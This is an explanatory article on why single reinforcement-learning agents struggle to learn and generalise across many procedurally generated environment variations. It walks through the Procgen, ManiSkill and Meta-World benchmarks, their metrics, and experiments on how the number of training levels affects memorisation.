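# Why it is hard to train one reinforcement-learning agent across many procedurally generated environment variations

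## What does it mean to train one agent on many environment variations?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. For much of the field's history, researchers tested each program in the same environment where it had trained. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the usual benchmarks of the time, Atari games and simulated robots, worked this way, and that the resulting programs often broke down after slight changes to the environment. A harder goal is to train a single program to handle many variations of an environment, such as hundreds of levels of a game or chairs of many different shapes.

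Agents fall short of that aim in two ways. Some do well on the variations they practised on but badly on new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that agents which had mastered ten levels of a video game often failed catastrophically on the eleventh. Others never get good even at the variations they practise on. Jia, Li and colleagues (2022) noted in *Improving Policy Optimization with Generalist-Specialist Learning* that an agent practising on a thousand game levels could still perform poorly after hundreds of millions of steps.

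### The vocabulary, through one platform game

CoinRun is a simple platform game that Cobbe and colleagues built for their 2018 experiments. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Stationary and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The level ends when the character dies or reaches the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

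The *agent* is the program that controls the character, and the game is its *environment*. At each time step the agent picks an *action*, such as moving left or jumping. The *state* is everything about the game at that moment that affects what happens next, such as the character's position and each enemy's position and direction. The agent usually receives only part of the state. In the current version of CoinRun, it receives one small colour image, and a still image does not show velocity. An earlier version painted the velocity onto the image, and removing it made the game considerably harder.

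The *reward* is the number the agent receives from the environment after each action. In CoinRun it is zero except when the character collects the coin, which is worth 10 points in the current version. An *episode* is one run from start to finish, and the *return* is the total reward collected in it. Researchers usually discount later rewards by multiplying the reward at step *t* by γ^*t*, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. Cobbe and colleagues used γ = 0.999 because a very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. With that setting, a 10-point coin adds about 9.5 to the discounted return if collected at step 50 and about 6.1 if collected at step 500, so the agent has a mild incentive to finish quickly.

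A *policy* is the agent's rule for acting. Given a state (or an image), it assigns a probability to each action. A neural network computes these probabilities, and learning changes them. A *value function* predicts the agent's return from a given state onward if it keeps following its current policy. The value is close to 10 when the character is one safe step from the coin, and zero once it has started falling into a chasm. Many algorithms train a second network to learn the value function, then make an action more probable if it turns out better than predicted and less probable if it turns out worse. The policy is usually called the *actor* and the value function the *critic*.

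Two such algorithms appear throughout this literature. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced by Schulman, Wolski and colleagues in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), alternates between playing the game with the current policy and making several passes of learning over that experience, which it then discards. It also limits how far each round of learning can move the policy away from the one that collected the data. The batch size determines how much new data each round brings in, and the number of passes determines how often the algorithm reuses it (*The Impact of On-Policy Parallelized Data Collection on Deep Reinforcement Learning Networks*, 2025).

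Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores its past experience and keeps learning from it, including steps taken by much earlier versions of the policy. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) proposed this reuse in *Soft Actor-Critic* as a way to reduce the large amount of new data that methods such as PPO need. SAC also rewards the actor for randomness, so the actor learns to succeed at the task while acting as randomly as possible.

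### Where the variations come from

An algorithm creates the levels of CoinRun according to rules, a method called *procedural generation*. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, credit this method with training agents that handle a whole distribution of levels instead of a few particular ones. The generator starts from a *seed*, a whole number that fixes all its "random" choices, so the same seed always yields the same level. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, report that in CoinRun these choices include the number and type of platform sections, the locations of the crates, the kinds and positions of the obstacles, and the artwork. There are 2^32 possible seeds, about four billion, so they could train an agent on a fixed set of levels and still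 have a practically endless supply of unseen levels from the same generator.

Environments in this research can vary in their seeds, layouts, objects or tasks. Layouts include the walls of a maze or the rooms a robot has to cross. In ManiSkill, a set of simulated manipulation problems, a robot has to push chairs that differ in shape and in how their parts connect. In Meta-World, a benchmark with one simulated robot arm, the task varies, from opening a door to pressing a button.

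The categories overlap. A Procgen seed determines a layout, and every Meta-World task also comes with many object and goal positions. *Meta-World* (Yu, Quillen and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes parametric from non-parametric variation. Tasks of the form "reach the puck" vary parametrically because they differ only in where the puck lies, so a few coordinates describe the whole family. The difference between "reach the puck" and "open the window" is non-parametric because no setting of those coordinates turns one into the other. The benchmark deliberately includes both kinds, since an agent could memorise positions if doors always stood in one place and drawers in another.

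The experimenter's control over the variations also matters. Kirk and colleagues separate environments in which one can only choose a seed from those in which one can directly set the number of enemies or the friction of the floor. If one can set the friction, one can train on low values and test on high ones. Seeds have no useful order, so level 42 is no more similar to level 41 than to level 9,000, and one can only train on some seeds and test on others.

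### The contextual Markov decision process

The standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning problem is the *Markov decision process*. It consists of states, actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a reward rule and a distribution of starting states, usually with a discount factor. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the present state and action. A single level of CoinRun is one such process.

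Researchers usually model a collection of levels as a *contextual* Markov decision process, which Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) proposed in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. It has a set of contexts and a rule that assigns each context *c* its own decision process *M*(*c*). In CoinRun *c* is the seed, in ManiSkill the chair, and in Meta-World the task. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a context from a distribution *p*(*c*) and keeps it until the episode ends. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) uses an equivalent formulation in which the context is a part of the state that never changes within an episode.

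The aim is then to find one policy π that maximises

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p(c)}\left[\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,\,M(c)}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]\right]$$

The inner part is the expected discounted return in one variation, where *r*_*t* is the reward at step *t* and *T* is the last step. The outer part averages that return over contexts. If an agent practises on 200 levels, *p*(*c*) gives each a weight of 1/200. In the final test, *p*(*c*) covers every seed the generator accepts, so the 200 practice levels contribute almost nothing to the average.

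An average score can also hide how performance varies across levels. Without discounting, an agent that always gets the coin on half the levels and never on the other half scores 5 out of 10, the same as an agent that gets it half the time on every level, but the two agents need quite different help.

What the agent has to learn depends heavily on whether it is told *c*. Meta-World provides *c*: in the ten-task version, the agent receives 39 numbers describing the scene and, as *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) explains, ten more that identify the task. These ten form a one-hot code, with a 1 in the position of the current task and 0 in the other nine. Some signal like this is almost unavoidable when the reward changes between variations. Yu and colleagues observe that closing a drawer and pushing a block can look almost identical for some starting positions, and an agent that cannot tell which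 of the two it is being rewarded for has no way to choose correctly.

Procgen, a suite of 16 generated games that includes CoinRun, does not pass the seed to the agent, so the agent has to work out from the picture what kind of situation it is in. The seed would be of little use on a new level, since nothing about seed 41 carries over to seed 42. On the practice levels, it would mainly help the agent look up memorised solutions.

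In other problems, the agent cannot identify the context from the picture alone and has to act to find out. Hallak and colleagues had websites in mind, where the context is a visitor's age, gender or location and the site can infer it only from the visitor's clicks. They noted that some loss is then certain in every episode, because the agent cannot play the right strategy until it has identified the context. But the context doesn't change during an episode, so what the agent learns about it early on stays true until the end.

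Benjamins and colleagues compared agents that received the context directly with agents that simply practised on a mixture of contexts. *Inferring Behavior-Specific Context Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that they found direct access did not always help, and that the best way to give an agent the context remained an open question.

### Generalists and specialists

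If an agent is told the context and there are only a few contexts, a simple approach is to learn a separate model for each one, as Hallak and colleagues mention in passing. Ten Meta-World tasks could have ten policies, with the task number deciding which policy runs. But each policy would have to learn from scratch how to move the arm to an object and grip it, though most of the tasks share those motions. The approach also fails for Procgen, because no policy has been trained for a new seed.

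Following Jia and colleagues, a *generalist* is a single policy trained on all the variations, and a *specialist* is a policy trained on a small subset of them. In most of their Procgen experiments, the generalist trained on 1,024 levels and each specialist on four. The generalist improved faster at the start but then stayed at a mediocre level for a long time, which they called a performance plateau. Specialists often reached high returns on their own few levels within a limited training budget.

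Specialists are therefore useful as a baseline even if nobody plans to deploy them. If a generalist scores 6 on a set of levels, it is unclear from that score alone whether the levels are hard or the generalist is poor. If specialists score 9 on the same levels, the levels are solvable and the generalist has fallen short.

### Two failures that one number can confuse

An agent's *generalisation gap* is its return on its training variations minus its return on held-out variations, which come from the same source but were not used in training. Researchers often report this gap, but it is easy to misread. For example, four hypothetical agents might play a game with a top score of 10, where pressing buttons at random earns about 3.

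| Agent | Training levels | Held-out levels | Gap | Points missed on training levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.5 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 9.5 | 6.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 6.8 |
| D | 5.5 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |

The gap alone is a poor way to rank these agents. C has the smallest gap because it has learned almost nothing and performs equally badly everywhere. A and D have identical gaps, although A has nearly solved the game and D has stalled halfway. B has by far the largest gap, but it still beats D on levels neither has seen.

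The last two columns add up to the points an agent misses on held-out levels. B misses 4 points and D misses 5, but most of B's loss comes from the move to new levels, while most of D's is already present on the training levels. A method that discourages memorising targets B's problem but does little for D, which needs to learn its own training levels better.

Real results show the same pattern. Cobbe and colleagues noted in the 2019 Procgen paper that some games had small gaps only because the agents did poorly on both sets of levels. Heist, a Procgen game in which the player collects coloured keys to unlock a gem, is a recent example. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, trained PPO agents on 200 Heist levels for 8 million steps and also measured the *random floor*, the return of a player that picks every action at random. On held-out levels, the trained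 agents averaged 2.88 and the random player 3.15, a difference well within the noise. In runs of 25 million steps, a gap opened because the agents' return on the training levels reached 6.94, against a floor of 3.54, while their held-out return did not change. These training budgets are small, so the results don't show how well PPO can eventually play Heist.

There can still be a reason to care about the gap. Kirk and colleagues point out that people rarely want to use an agent for benchmark games, and that a small gap gives some assurance that training performance will carry over to a new setting. On that view, one might prefer D to B. But if the training score is low, a small gap only suggests that performance will be low in the new setting too, and Kirk and colleagues advise reporting the gap alongside the held-out score, never instead of it.

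Some experiments cannot produce a generalization gap because they test the agent on the same tasks it trained on. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta-World's multi-task setting does this. A low success rate there therefore means the agent failed to learn the training tasks.

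## How do Procgen, ManiSkill and Meta-World measure the difficulty?

The three benchmarks differ in what they hold out of training. Procgen holds out some levels of each game. ManiSkill holds out individual objects, so a robot trains on some chairs and is tested on others. Meta-World has one kind of protocol that holds out whole tasks and another that holds out nothing.

### Procgen: many levels of one game

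Hand-made games have too few levels for a good split. Cobbe and colleagues describe an earlier benchmark that divided the levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog* into a training set and a test set. Agents generalised so poorly from the few training levels that progress was hard to measure. Procedural generation removes this shortage. OpenAI's announcement of the suite, *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), says it also aims for variety both across games and within each one, because CoinRun alone probably does not represent every challenge an agent can face.

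All 16 Procgen games share one interface. At each step the agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and picks one of 15 actions, some of which do nothing in some games. Researchers can therefore run the same training program on every game, but they normally train a new agent for each one. A generalist in Procgen is thus an agent that handles many levels of one game, such as Maze, without having trained on the others.

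The seed changes different things in different games. In Maze, where a mouse looks for cheese, it determines the size of the maze, from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25. In Leaper, a game similar to *Frogger*, it determines how many lanes of cars and floating logs the player has to cross. In BossFight, it determines the enemy's health and sequence of attacks. Two levels of the same game can therefore differ greatly in difficulty.

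Cobbe and colleagues tried to limit other sources of difficulty in Procgen. They believe that more than 99% of the levels are solvable. The games need almost no memory, and agents with memory score about as well as agents without it. Ordinary PPO finds enough reward to start learning when the levels are varied, but it may not on a single level. For eight of the games, they chose one hard level on which a random player almost never finds a reward, and PPO agents trained only on that level still scored zero after 200 million steps. They suggest that varied levels make exploration easier. An agent trained on one level therefore does not always beat an agent trained on many, and a low score from the single-level agent does not prove that the level is impossible.

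Procgen has two difficulty settings, "hard" and "easy", each with its own distribution of levels. Under the hard protocol, the agent trains on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 24 GPU-hours per game. Under the easy protocol, it trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which took about three GPU-hours. In both cases, the test levels come from the full distribution, of which the training levels are a tiny fraction. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 levels because, when they varied the size of the training set, agents began to generalise at around that number.

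Procgen also has a protocol for measuring how quickly an agent learns, in which the agent trains on the full distribution of levels. It rarely sees the same level twice, so it gains nothing by memorising levels. A low score means that the agent has learned too little from the levels it practised on.

The raw scores of the games are not comparable. A perfect player earns 10 in CoinRun and 40 in BigFish, a game about a fish that grows by eating smaller fish. Before averaging over games, Cobbe and colleagues therefore convert each return into a *normalised return*:

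$$R_{\text{norm}}=\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

Here *R* is the agent's average return and *R*_max is roughly the best achievable return. *R*_min is the return of an agent trained with its view of the screen masked. On the hard setting of CoinRun, *R*_min is 5 and *R*_max is 10, so an agent with an average return of 8 gets (8 − 5)/(10 − 5) = 0.6. In Heist, where *R*_min is 2 and *R*_max is 10, the same return gives 0.75.

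An *R*_min of 5 means that a blind CoinRun agent collects the coin about half the time. The agent cannot react to a particular level, but it can learn a habit that works on many levels, presumably running right and jumping. *R*_min can therefore be higher than a random agent's score.

The upper constant is less reliable in some games than in others. In eleven games the best possible score is obvious. For three more, the designers generated many levels and averaged the highest score available on each. For StarPilot and FruitBot, they used the score of a PPO agent trained for 8 billion steps, 40 times the usual number. A normalised return of 1 in those two games therefore matches a very long PPO run, and a better agent could exceed it.

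Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used Procgen's easy protocol in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. On a scale where 0 is the score of a blind agent and 1 that of a near-perfect one, the PPO baseline averaged 0.33 on unseen levels across the games, and their own algorithm averaged 0.40. Because these averages cover only unseen levels, readers cannot tell from them how much of the shortfall was already present on the 200 training levels. Researchers who also report the training score can use Procgen to measure both how well an agent learns the training levels and how well it generalises to new ones.

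Because Procgen's list of games is fixed, researchers can tune an algorithm to those 16. For a 2020 competition on the platform AIcrowd, the organisers added four secret games to the public ones.

### ManiSkill: a limited collection of real-looking objects

*ManiSkill* (Mu, Ling and colleagues, 2021) tests in simulation whether a robot can apply a skill learned on some objects to others of the same kind. A person who has learned to push one swivel chair, for example, can push almost any other, whatever its backrest or number of wheels. The benchmark has 162 articulated objects (objects with moving joints), divided among four tasks.

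| Task | What the robot must do | Training objects | Test objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCabinetDoor | Open one particular door of a cabinet | 42 | 10 |
| OpenCabinetDrawer | Open one particular drawer of a cabinet | 25 | 10 |
| PushChair | Push a swivel chair to a target with two arms, without toppling it | 26 | 10 |
| MoveBucket | Lift a bucket with a ball inside onto a platform, with two arms | 29 | 10 |

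Procgen generates its levels, but Mu and colleagues took these objects from PartNet-Mobility, a library of 3D models, and repaired many of them by hand. They argue that objects generated by rules are often less complex than real ones. An earlier benchmark with generated doors, for instance, did not include cabinets with several doors of different sizes. The simulator does randomise smaller things in each episode, such as the robot's starting position and the friction in the joints.

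ManiSkill's realism limits it to a small test sample. The PushChair test has only ten chairs, so an agent that learns to handle one more of them gains ten percentage points. In Procgen, researchers can get a more precise estimate by generating more test levels.

The robot carries three cameras that together cover its surroundings. The agent receives either colour images with a depth value for every pixel or a *point cloud*, a set of coloured points on the visible surfaces. Another mode supplies the exact position of everything, but Mu and colleagues consider it unsuitable for studying generalisation because a real robot would not have that information. The agent never receives a number identifying the object and has to judge the object's shape from what it sees. In the cabinet tasks, a mask marks the target door or drawer because the scene alone would not show which one to open.

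Each episode ends in success or failure. To succeed with a chair, for example, the agent must bring it to rest upright within 15 centimetres of the target in at most 200 steps. The metric is the mean success rate on the test objects. The researchers found at least one way to complete the task with every object, so an agent that fails on its training chairs is not failing because the task is impossible.

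### Why ManiSkill's demonstrations came from one agent per object

Mu and colleagues wanted people without reinforcement-learning expertise to be able to use the benchmark, so they supplied about 36,000 *demonstrations*, which are recordings of successful attempts that an agent can learn from by imitation. There are 300 for each training object. The obvious way to produce the demonstrations was to train one agent on all the objects of a task and record it.

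They tried this with SAC on the drawer task under favourable conditions. The agent received exact positions instead of camera images and a hand-designed reward that increased as the robot approached the handle and then as the drawer opened. Every run lasted one million steps.

| Number of cabinets in training | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 100% | 82% | 2% | 0% |

The aim was to record demonstrations on the training cabinets, so the results did not depend on generalisation to new ones. Performance dropped because the agent failed to learn the training variations themselves, even when there were only ten.

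The experiment does not establish why. Every run lasted a million steps, so an agent training on 20 cabinets had about 50,000 steps for each. A much longer run might have recovered some of the loss. The exact-position input may also have contributed. Mu and colleagues describe it as consisting of data such as object poses and joint angles, which reveal little about a cabinet's shape, so the agent may have struggled to tell cabinets apart. Still, if practice on one cabinet had helped much with the next, success should not have fallen to 2% with ten cabinets.

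The researchers then switched to an approach they call divide and conquer. They trained a separate SAC agent on each object for two million steps, so each agent learned only one variation. They retrained the few agents that succeeded less than 30% of the time, then recorded 300 successes from each agent on its own object. The whole process took about two days on four machines with eight GPUs each.

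A single policy still has to learn from all those recordings. Mu and colleagues trained a standard point-cloud network to copy the demonstrated actions. With 300 demonstrations of one cabinet, it opened the drawer in 68% of attempts. With demonstrations of all 25 training cabinets, it succeeded 24% of the time on those same cabinets and 11% of the time on ten new ones. The success rate therefore fell more when the network had to learn many cabinets than when it was tested on new ones. On chairs, it succeeded 11% of the time in training and 9% in testing, a small gap because the network had learned so little. These results come from imitation rather than trial-and-error learning, so the numbers do not carry over directly to PPO or SAC.

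### ManiSkill2 and ManiSkill3

*ManiSkill2* (Gu, Xiang and colleagues, 2023), the second version, has 20 families of tasks and more than 2,000 objects. It added high-precision assembly, such as plugging in a charger with half a millimetre to spare, and soft materials such as clay and water. Nine of the families include test objects that are not used in training. In one, the robot picks up household items from the standard YCB collection. It trains on 74 of them, and the test adds 40 confidential objects from other sources. Another family has 1,600 training shapes and 150 test shapes, and a third has 60 training faucets and 18 test faucets. In the other eleven families, the test changes only things like starting positions, obstacle layouts or target shapes.

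The official score in the nine families with held-out objects combines results on training and held-out objects. For the drawer task, each of the two evaluation stages consists of 125 episodes on training cabinets and 125 on new ones. A robot that succeeds on 80% of the training cabinets and 20% of the new ones would therefore score 50%, as would a robot that succeeds on half of each. Separate success rates are needed to distinguish the first robot's generalisation problem from the second's learning problem. Gu and colleagues report both rates in their experiments, where the main results concern training objects.

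Success rates also depend on how strictly the designers define success. In the AssemblingKits family, the robot has to drop a piece into a matching slot. One method had a success rate of 18% under ManiSkill2's rule, which requires the piece to fit into the slot, and 99% under an older rule that only compared the piece's position and angle with the target.

The third version is mainly a faster simulator. Mu and colleagues measured about 30 to 50 frames per second in the original ManiSkill with the cameras on, a rate at which 25 million frames take roughly a week. Tao, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating GPU Parallelized Robot Simulation and Rendering for Generalizable Embodied AI*, moved both the physics and the rendering onto the GPU and reached more than 30,000 frames per second in some tasks. At that speed the same amount of experience takes about a quarter of an hour. (The hardware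 differed too, so not all of the speed-up comes from the software.)

ManiSkill's simulator can also put a different object in each of its parallel copies. In the drawer task, each copy has its own cabinet, with its own number of drawers, and the agent learns from all of them at once. Training a generalist with PPO, which needs large amounts of fresh data, therefore takes much less compute.

It is unclear how much current ManiSkill3 work tests on unseen objects. Tao and colleagues describe no reserved set of test objects among the simulator's core features. They say they wanted to provide templates for users to build on, more than a long list of finished tasks in each category, so whoever runs the experiment chooses the test objects. They suggest, for example, training PPO on every YCB object at once, which would leave no unseen YCB objects. A ManiSkill3 success rate may therefore describe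 only training objects, unless the researchers state that they held some out.

### Meta-World: fifty jobs for one robot arm

Meta-World has 50 tasks for one simulated arm. Each action is four numbers, three for moving the gripper and one for its fingers.

A Meta-World agent observes 39 numbers instead of images. Eighteen give the gripper's position, how far open it is, and the position and orientation of up to two objects at the current step. Another eighteen give the same information for the previous step, and three give the goal's position. If a task has only one object, the entries for the second are zeros. An agent therefore cannot fail in Meta-World because it misread an image, which is always a possible explanation in ManiSkill or Procgen.

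Each Meta-World task has 50 combinations of object and goal positions. The multi-task protocol MT10 has ten tasks and therefore 500 variations, and MT50 has 2,500. Yu and colleagues gave these totals in the 2021 version of their paper but also described the positions in MT10 and MT50 as fixed. In the current software, as McLean and colleagues describe it, the positions vary, and an evaluation runs 50 episodes per task, one for each goal location.

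Yu and colleagues tested MT10 and MT50 agents on the same tasks they were trained on, to study whether one policy can learn many distinct skills before asking whether it can transfer them. They also checked that existing algorithms can learn each of the 50 tasks individually, so a shortfall in MT50 comes from learning the tasks together or from too little training for so many tasks.

Meta-World also uses the mean success rate, and for most tasks success means that the object ends up within a few centimetres of its goal. In the 2021 results, a multi-task version of SAC succeeded 68% of the time on MT10 and 38.5% on MT50. When McLean and colleagues reran more recent methods in 2025, a network design called soft modularisation reached 85% on MT10 and 66% on MT50 with the newer of Meta-World's two reward versions.

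McLean and colleagues also made MT25, a set of tasks that takes about half the computing time of MT50. They chose 12 tasks that agents had solved in MT50 training and 13 that the agents had not solved.

Meta-World's ML10 and ML45 protocols (ML stands for meta-learning) train the agent on 10 or 45 tasks and then test it on five new ones. The agent receives no task code, and zeros replace the goal's coordinates, so it has to work out the task by trial and error. McLean and colleagues allow ten practice episodes on a new task before they measure success. Procgen counts the agent's first attempt at a new level, so it measures how well the agent performs without practice on that level, whereas ML10 and ML45 measure how quickly it adapts. A simpler protocol, ML1, uses a single task and holds out 50 positions of the object or goal.

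Yu and colleagues' 2021 training and test scores for Meta-World's ML protocols show both poor learning of the training tasks and poor generalization to new ones. RL², which uses a network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next, succeeded on 87% of attempts at the ML10 training tasks but only 36% at the new ones. MAML, which looks for starting weights from which a few updates are enough to learn a task, succeeded on 41% of attempts at the ML45 training tasks and 40% at the new ones. It did almost as well on new tasks as on training tasks, but it failed most attempts at both. The comparison is rough because there are only five test tasks, each worth 20 percentage points of the average, and the designers picked training tasks that resemble them.

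The table below compares the protocols. "Learning" means poor scores on the training variations, and "generalisation" means the further drop in scores on new ones.

| Protocol | What varies | Is the agent told the context? | Are test variations held out? | Metric | Failures it can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procgen, 200 or 500 training levels | Levels of one game | No, it sees only the image | Yes, in effect | Return, normalised for averages | Both, if researchers also report training scores |
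| Procgen, full distribution | Levels of one game | No | No | Return, normalised for averages | Learning |
| ManiSkill | Object, starting positions, friction | No object number, but a mask marks the target door or drawer | Yes, ten objects per task | Mean success rate | Both, if researchers also report training scores |
| ManiSkill2 | Objects in nine families; positions, layouts or target shapes in the others | No object number, but often the goal or target position | In nine of 20 families | Mean success rate over old and new objects together | Both, if researchers separate old objects from new |
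| ManiSkill3 | Objects, scenes and positions | Depends on the task | Up to the experimenter | Usually success rate | Learning; generalisation only with a held-out set |
| Meta-World MT10 and MT50 | Task, object and goal positions | Yes, task code and goal position | No | Mean success rate | Learning |
| Meta-World ML10 and ML45 | Task, object and goal positions | No, and the goal is hidden | Yes, five tasks | Mean success rate after practice episodes | Both |

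## How many training levels does an agent need before it stops memorising them?

Cobbe and colleagues built CoinRun to answer this question. They trained otherwise identical agents on very different numbers of levels to find how many were needed for scores on new levels to match scores on the training levels.

### CoinRun, from 100 levels to two million

In the 2018 study, researchers trained nine agents with PPO for 256 million steps each. Eight trained on fixed sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, playing a random level from their set in each episode. The ninth got a new seed every episode and played about two million different levels. The researchers then scored each agent over 10,000 episodes without further learning, and repeated everything five times with newly generated training sets.

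They ran the experiment with two neural networks. The *Nature-CNN*, a common choice for Atari games, has three convolutional layers, which scan an image for local patterns. The *IMPALA-CNN* has 15 layers, with shortcuts that carry the signal past some of them. The table gives the percentage of levels the agents solved.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training levels | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training levels | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
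|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Agents trained on 100 levels solved nearly all of them but only two thirds of the new ones. In the later Procgen version of the game, a blind agent collects the coin about half the time, so two thirds is less impressive than it sounds. Training lasted 256 million steps, or two million episodes, so an agent with 100 levels played each of them about 20,000 times and had plenty of opportunity to memorise them. An agent with 16,000 levels played each one only about 125 times.

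The number of levels needed depends on the network. With the IMPALA-CNN, the gap shrank to about two points at 4,000 levels and had practically vanished at 16,000. With the Nature-CNN, it was still 12 points at 4,000 levels. At 100 levels, though, the deeper IMPALA-CNN did no better than the Nature-CNN on new levels, and it pulled ahead only with a larger training set.

The Nature-CNN had two problems that this literature tends to confuse. With 100 training levels, it generalised poorly. With 16,000, its generalisation gap was below two points, so it had mostly stopped memorising. But it still failed on about 11% of its training levels because it could not fully learn them in the time available.

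### Remedies that need no extra levels

Cobbe and colleagues then kept the training set at 500 levels and tried other ways to shrink the gap. A bigger IMPALA-CNN, with five residual blocks (groups of layers with a shortcut) instead of three and twice as many channels, did better on new levels, but further increases in size brought diminishing returns.

They also tried four standard techniques from supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples:

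- *L2 regularisation* adds a penalty for large weights. It noticeably reduced the gap, and a penalty of 10⁻⁴ worked best.
- *Dropout* switches off a random fraction of the network's units during training. The best fraction was 10%, but dropout helped less than L2 regularisation, and the agents needed twice as many steps because they learned more slowly.
- *Data augmentation* alters the training images. Here the researchers covered random rectangles of each image with random colours, so that the agent could not rely on one particular patch of scenery. This improved scores on new levels.
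- *Batch normalisation* rescales the output of each layer using the statistics of the current batch of data. It gave a significant boost.

Combining L2 regularisation, augmentation and batch normalisation worked only slightly better than the best of the three alone. Cobbe and colleagues took this as a hint that the techniques address similar underlying causes.

Randomness helped more than any of these techniques. One version sometimes replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one, and another increased the bonus PPO gave the agent for varying its choices. Both changes improved generalisation by a similar amount. A plausible reason is that an agent cannot replay a memorised sequence of actions if some of its actions are random. These runs lasted 512 million steps, twice the usual length, and the researchers had little success in combining randomness with the other techniques.

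All of these tests used 500 levels. They show that an agent can learn more from a small training set, but not how many extra levels would give the same improvement as each technique.

### More levels can raise the training score

In the 2019 Procgen paper, Cobbe and colleagues repeated the experiment on all 16 games. They trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on held-out levels. Agents strongly overfitted to the small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

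In many Procgen games, the training score rose once the number of training levels passed a certain size. This was surprising because in supervised learning, a network usually scores lower on its training data as the data set grows, since there is more to fit.

Cobbe and colleagues had already seen this in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant of CoinRun in which the agent explores a large level to collect several coins. They trained agents whose networks had memory for two billion steps.

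| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 5.7 |
| 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| 6,400 | 11.7 | 11.4 |
| 25,600 | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| 102,400 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| 409,600 | 15.2 | 15.2 |
| Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

As the number of training levels grows, the agent's score on those levels first falls and then climbs past its starting point. One explanation is an *implicit curriculum*. Generated levels differ in difficulty, so the agent can learn skills on the easy ones that later help on the hard ones, without anyone arranging the levels in order. This only works if the skills transfer between levels. An agent can score well on a few hundred levels by learning each one separately, but with many thousands it gets too little practice on each, so it does better to learn skills that work on all of them. Those skills then raise its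 training score too.

The explanation fits the dip in the middle of the table, where the set is already hard to memorise but still too small to teach general skills well. It also fits the earlier finding that agents trained on one hard Procgen level never found any reward. But it remains a hypothesis. Easy levels alone cannot explain the rise, because a random set of 100 levels contains about the same share of them as a set of 100,000. The explanation also depends on agents learning differently when they have more levels, and the score curves do not test this directly.

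The ManiSkill cabinets showed the opposite pattern, with success falling sharply as the number of cabinets grew. Too little practice per variation cannot be the whole reason, because an agent that spreads 200 million steps over 100,000 Procgen levels gets only about 2,000 steps on each, while the ManiSkill agent with 20 cabinets got 50,000 on each. Practice on one Procgen level apparently helps with other levels far more than practice on one cabinet helped with other cabinets, although the two experiments also used different algorithms and very different total numbers of training steps.

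In *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025), researchers trained PPO agents to navigate either one scene or four. Training on four improved results in unseen scenes but worsened them on routes the agents had already practised. The researchers suspect the agents were confused because similar start and goal positions required different paths in different scenes. Four scenes may simply lie on the falling part of the curve.

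The number of levels needed also varies by task. Cobbe and colleagues tested agents on RandomMazes, in which the agent sees only the nine-by-nine patch of cells around it and has to remember where it has been. Agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them and 87% of new ones. The gap did not fall to one percentage point until the training set reached 64,000 mazes. In this game, too, the training score rose with the size of the set, from 92% at 1,000 mazes to 99% at 16,000.

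The number of levels needed can also depend on how the agent learns. In a grid-world experiment in *Latent learning* (2025), 100 maps were enough for agents that imitated an expert, but reinforcement-learning agents performed much worse at test time when their training maps were cut from 3,072 to 100.

### Levels in a fixed order

Many older game benchmarks present the same levels in the same order every time. Cobbe and colleagues imitated this in Procgen, using the easy setting to make learning more feasible. Each episode started on the same first level, and the agent moved to the next level in the sequence each time it completed one. A failure ended the episode. In principle the agent could reach any number of levels, but it rarely got past the twentieth.

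In most games, the agents learned almost nothing about the game in general, even though they became competent on the first several levels and their training curves suggested steady progress. The researchers found this by testing the agents on levels in random order.

The generator could have supplied endless levels here, but the agent never saw most of them. Every episode began with level one, and only a successful agent reached level ten, so its experience was concentrated on a handful of levels. The number of levels the agent plays, and how evenly it plays them, therefore matter more than the number the generator can produce.

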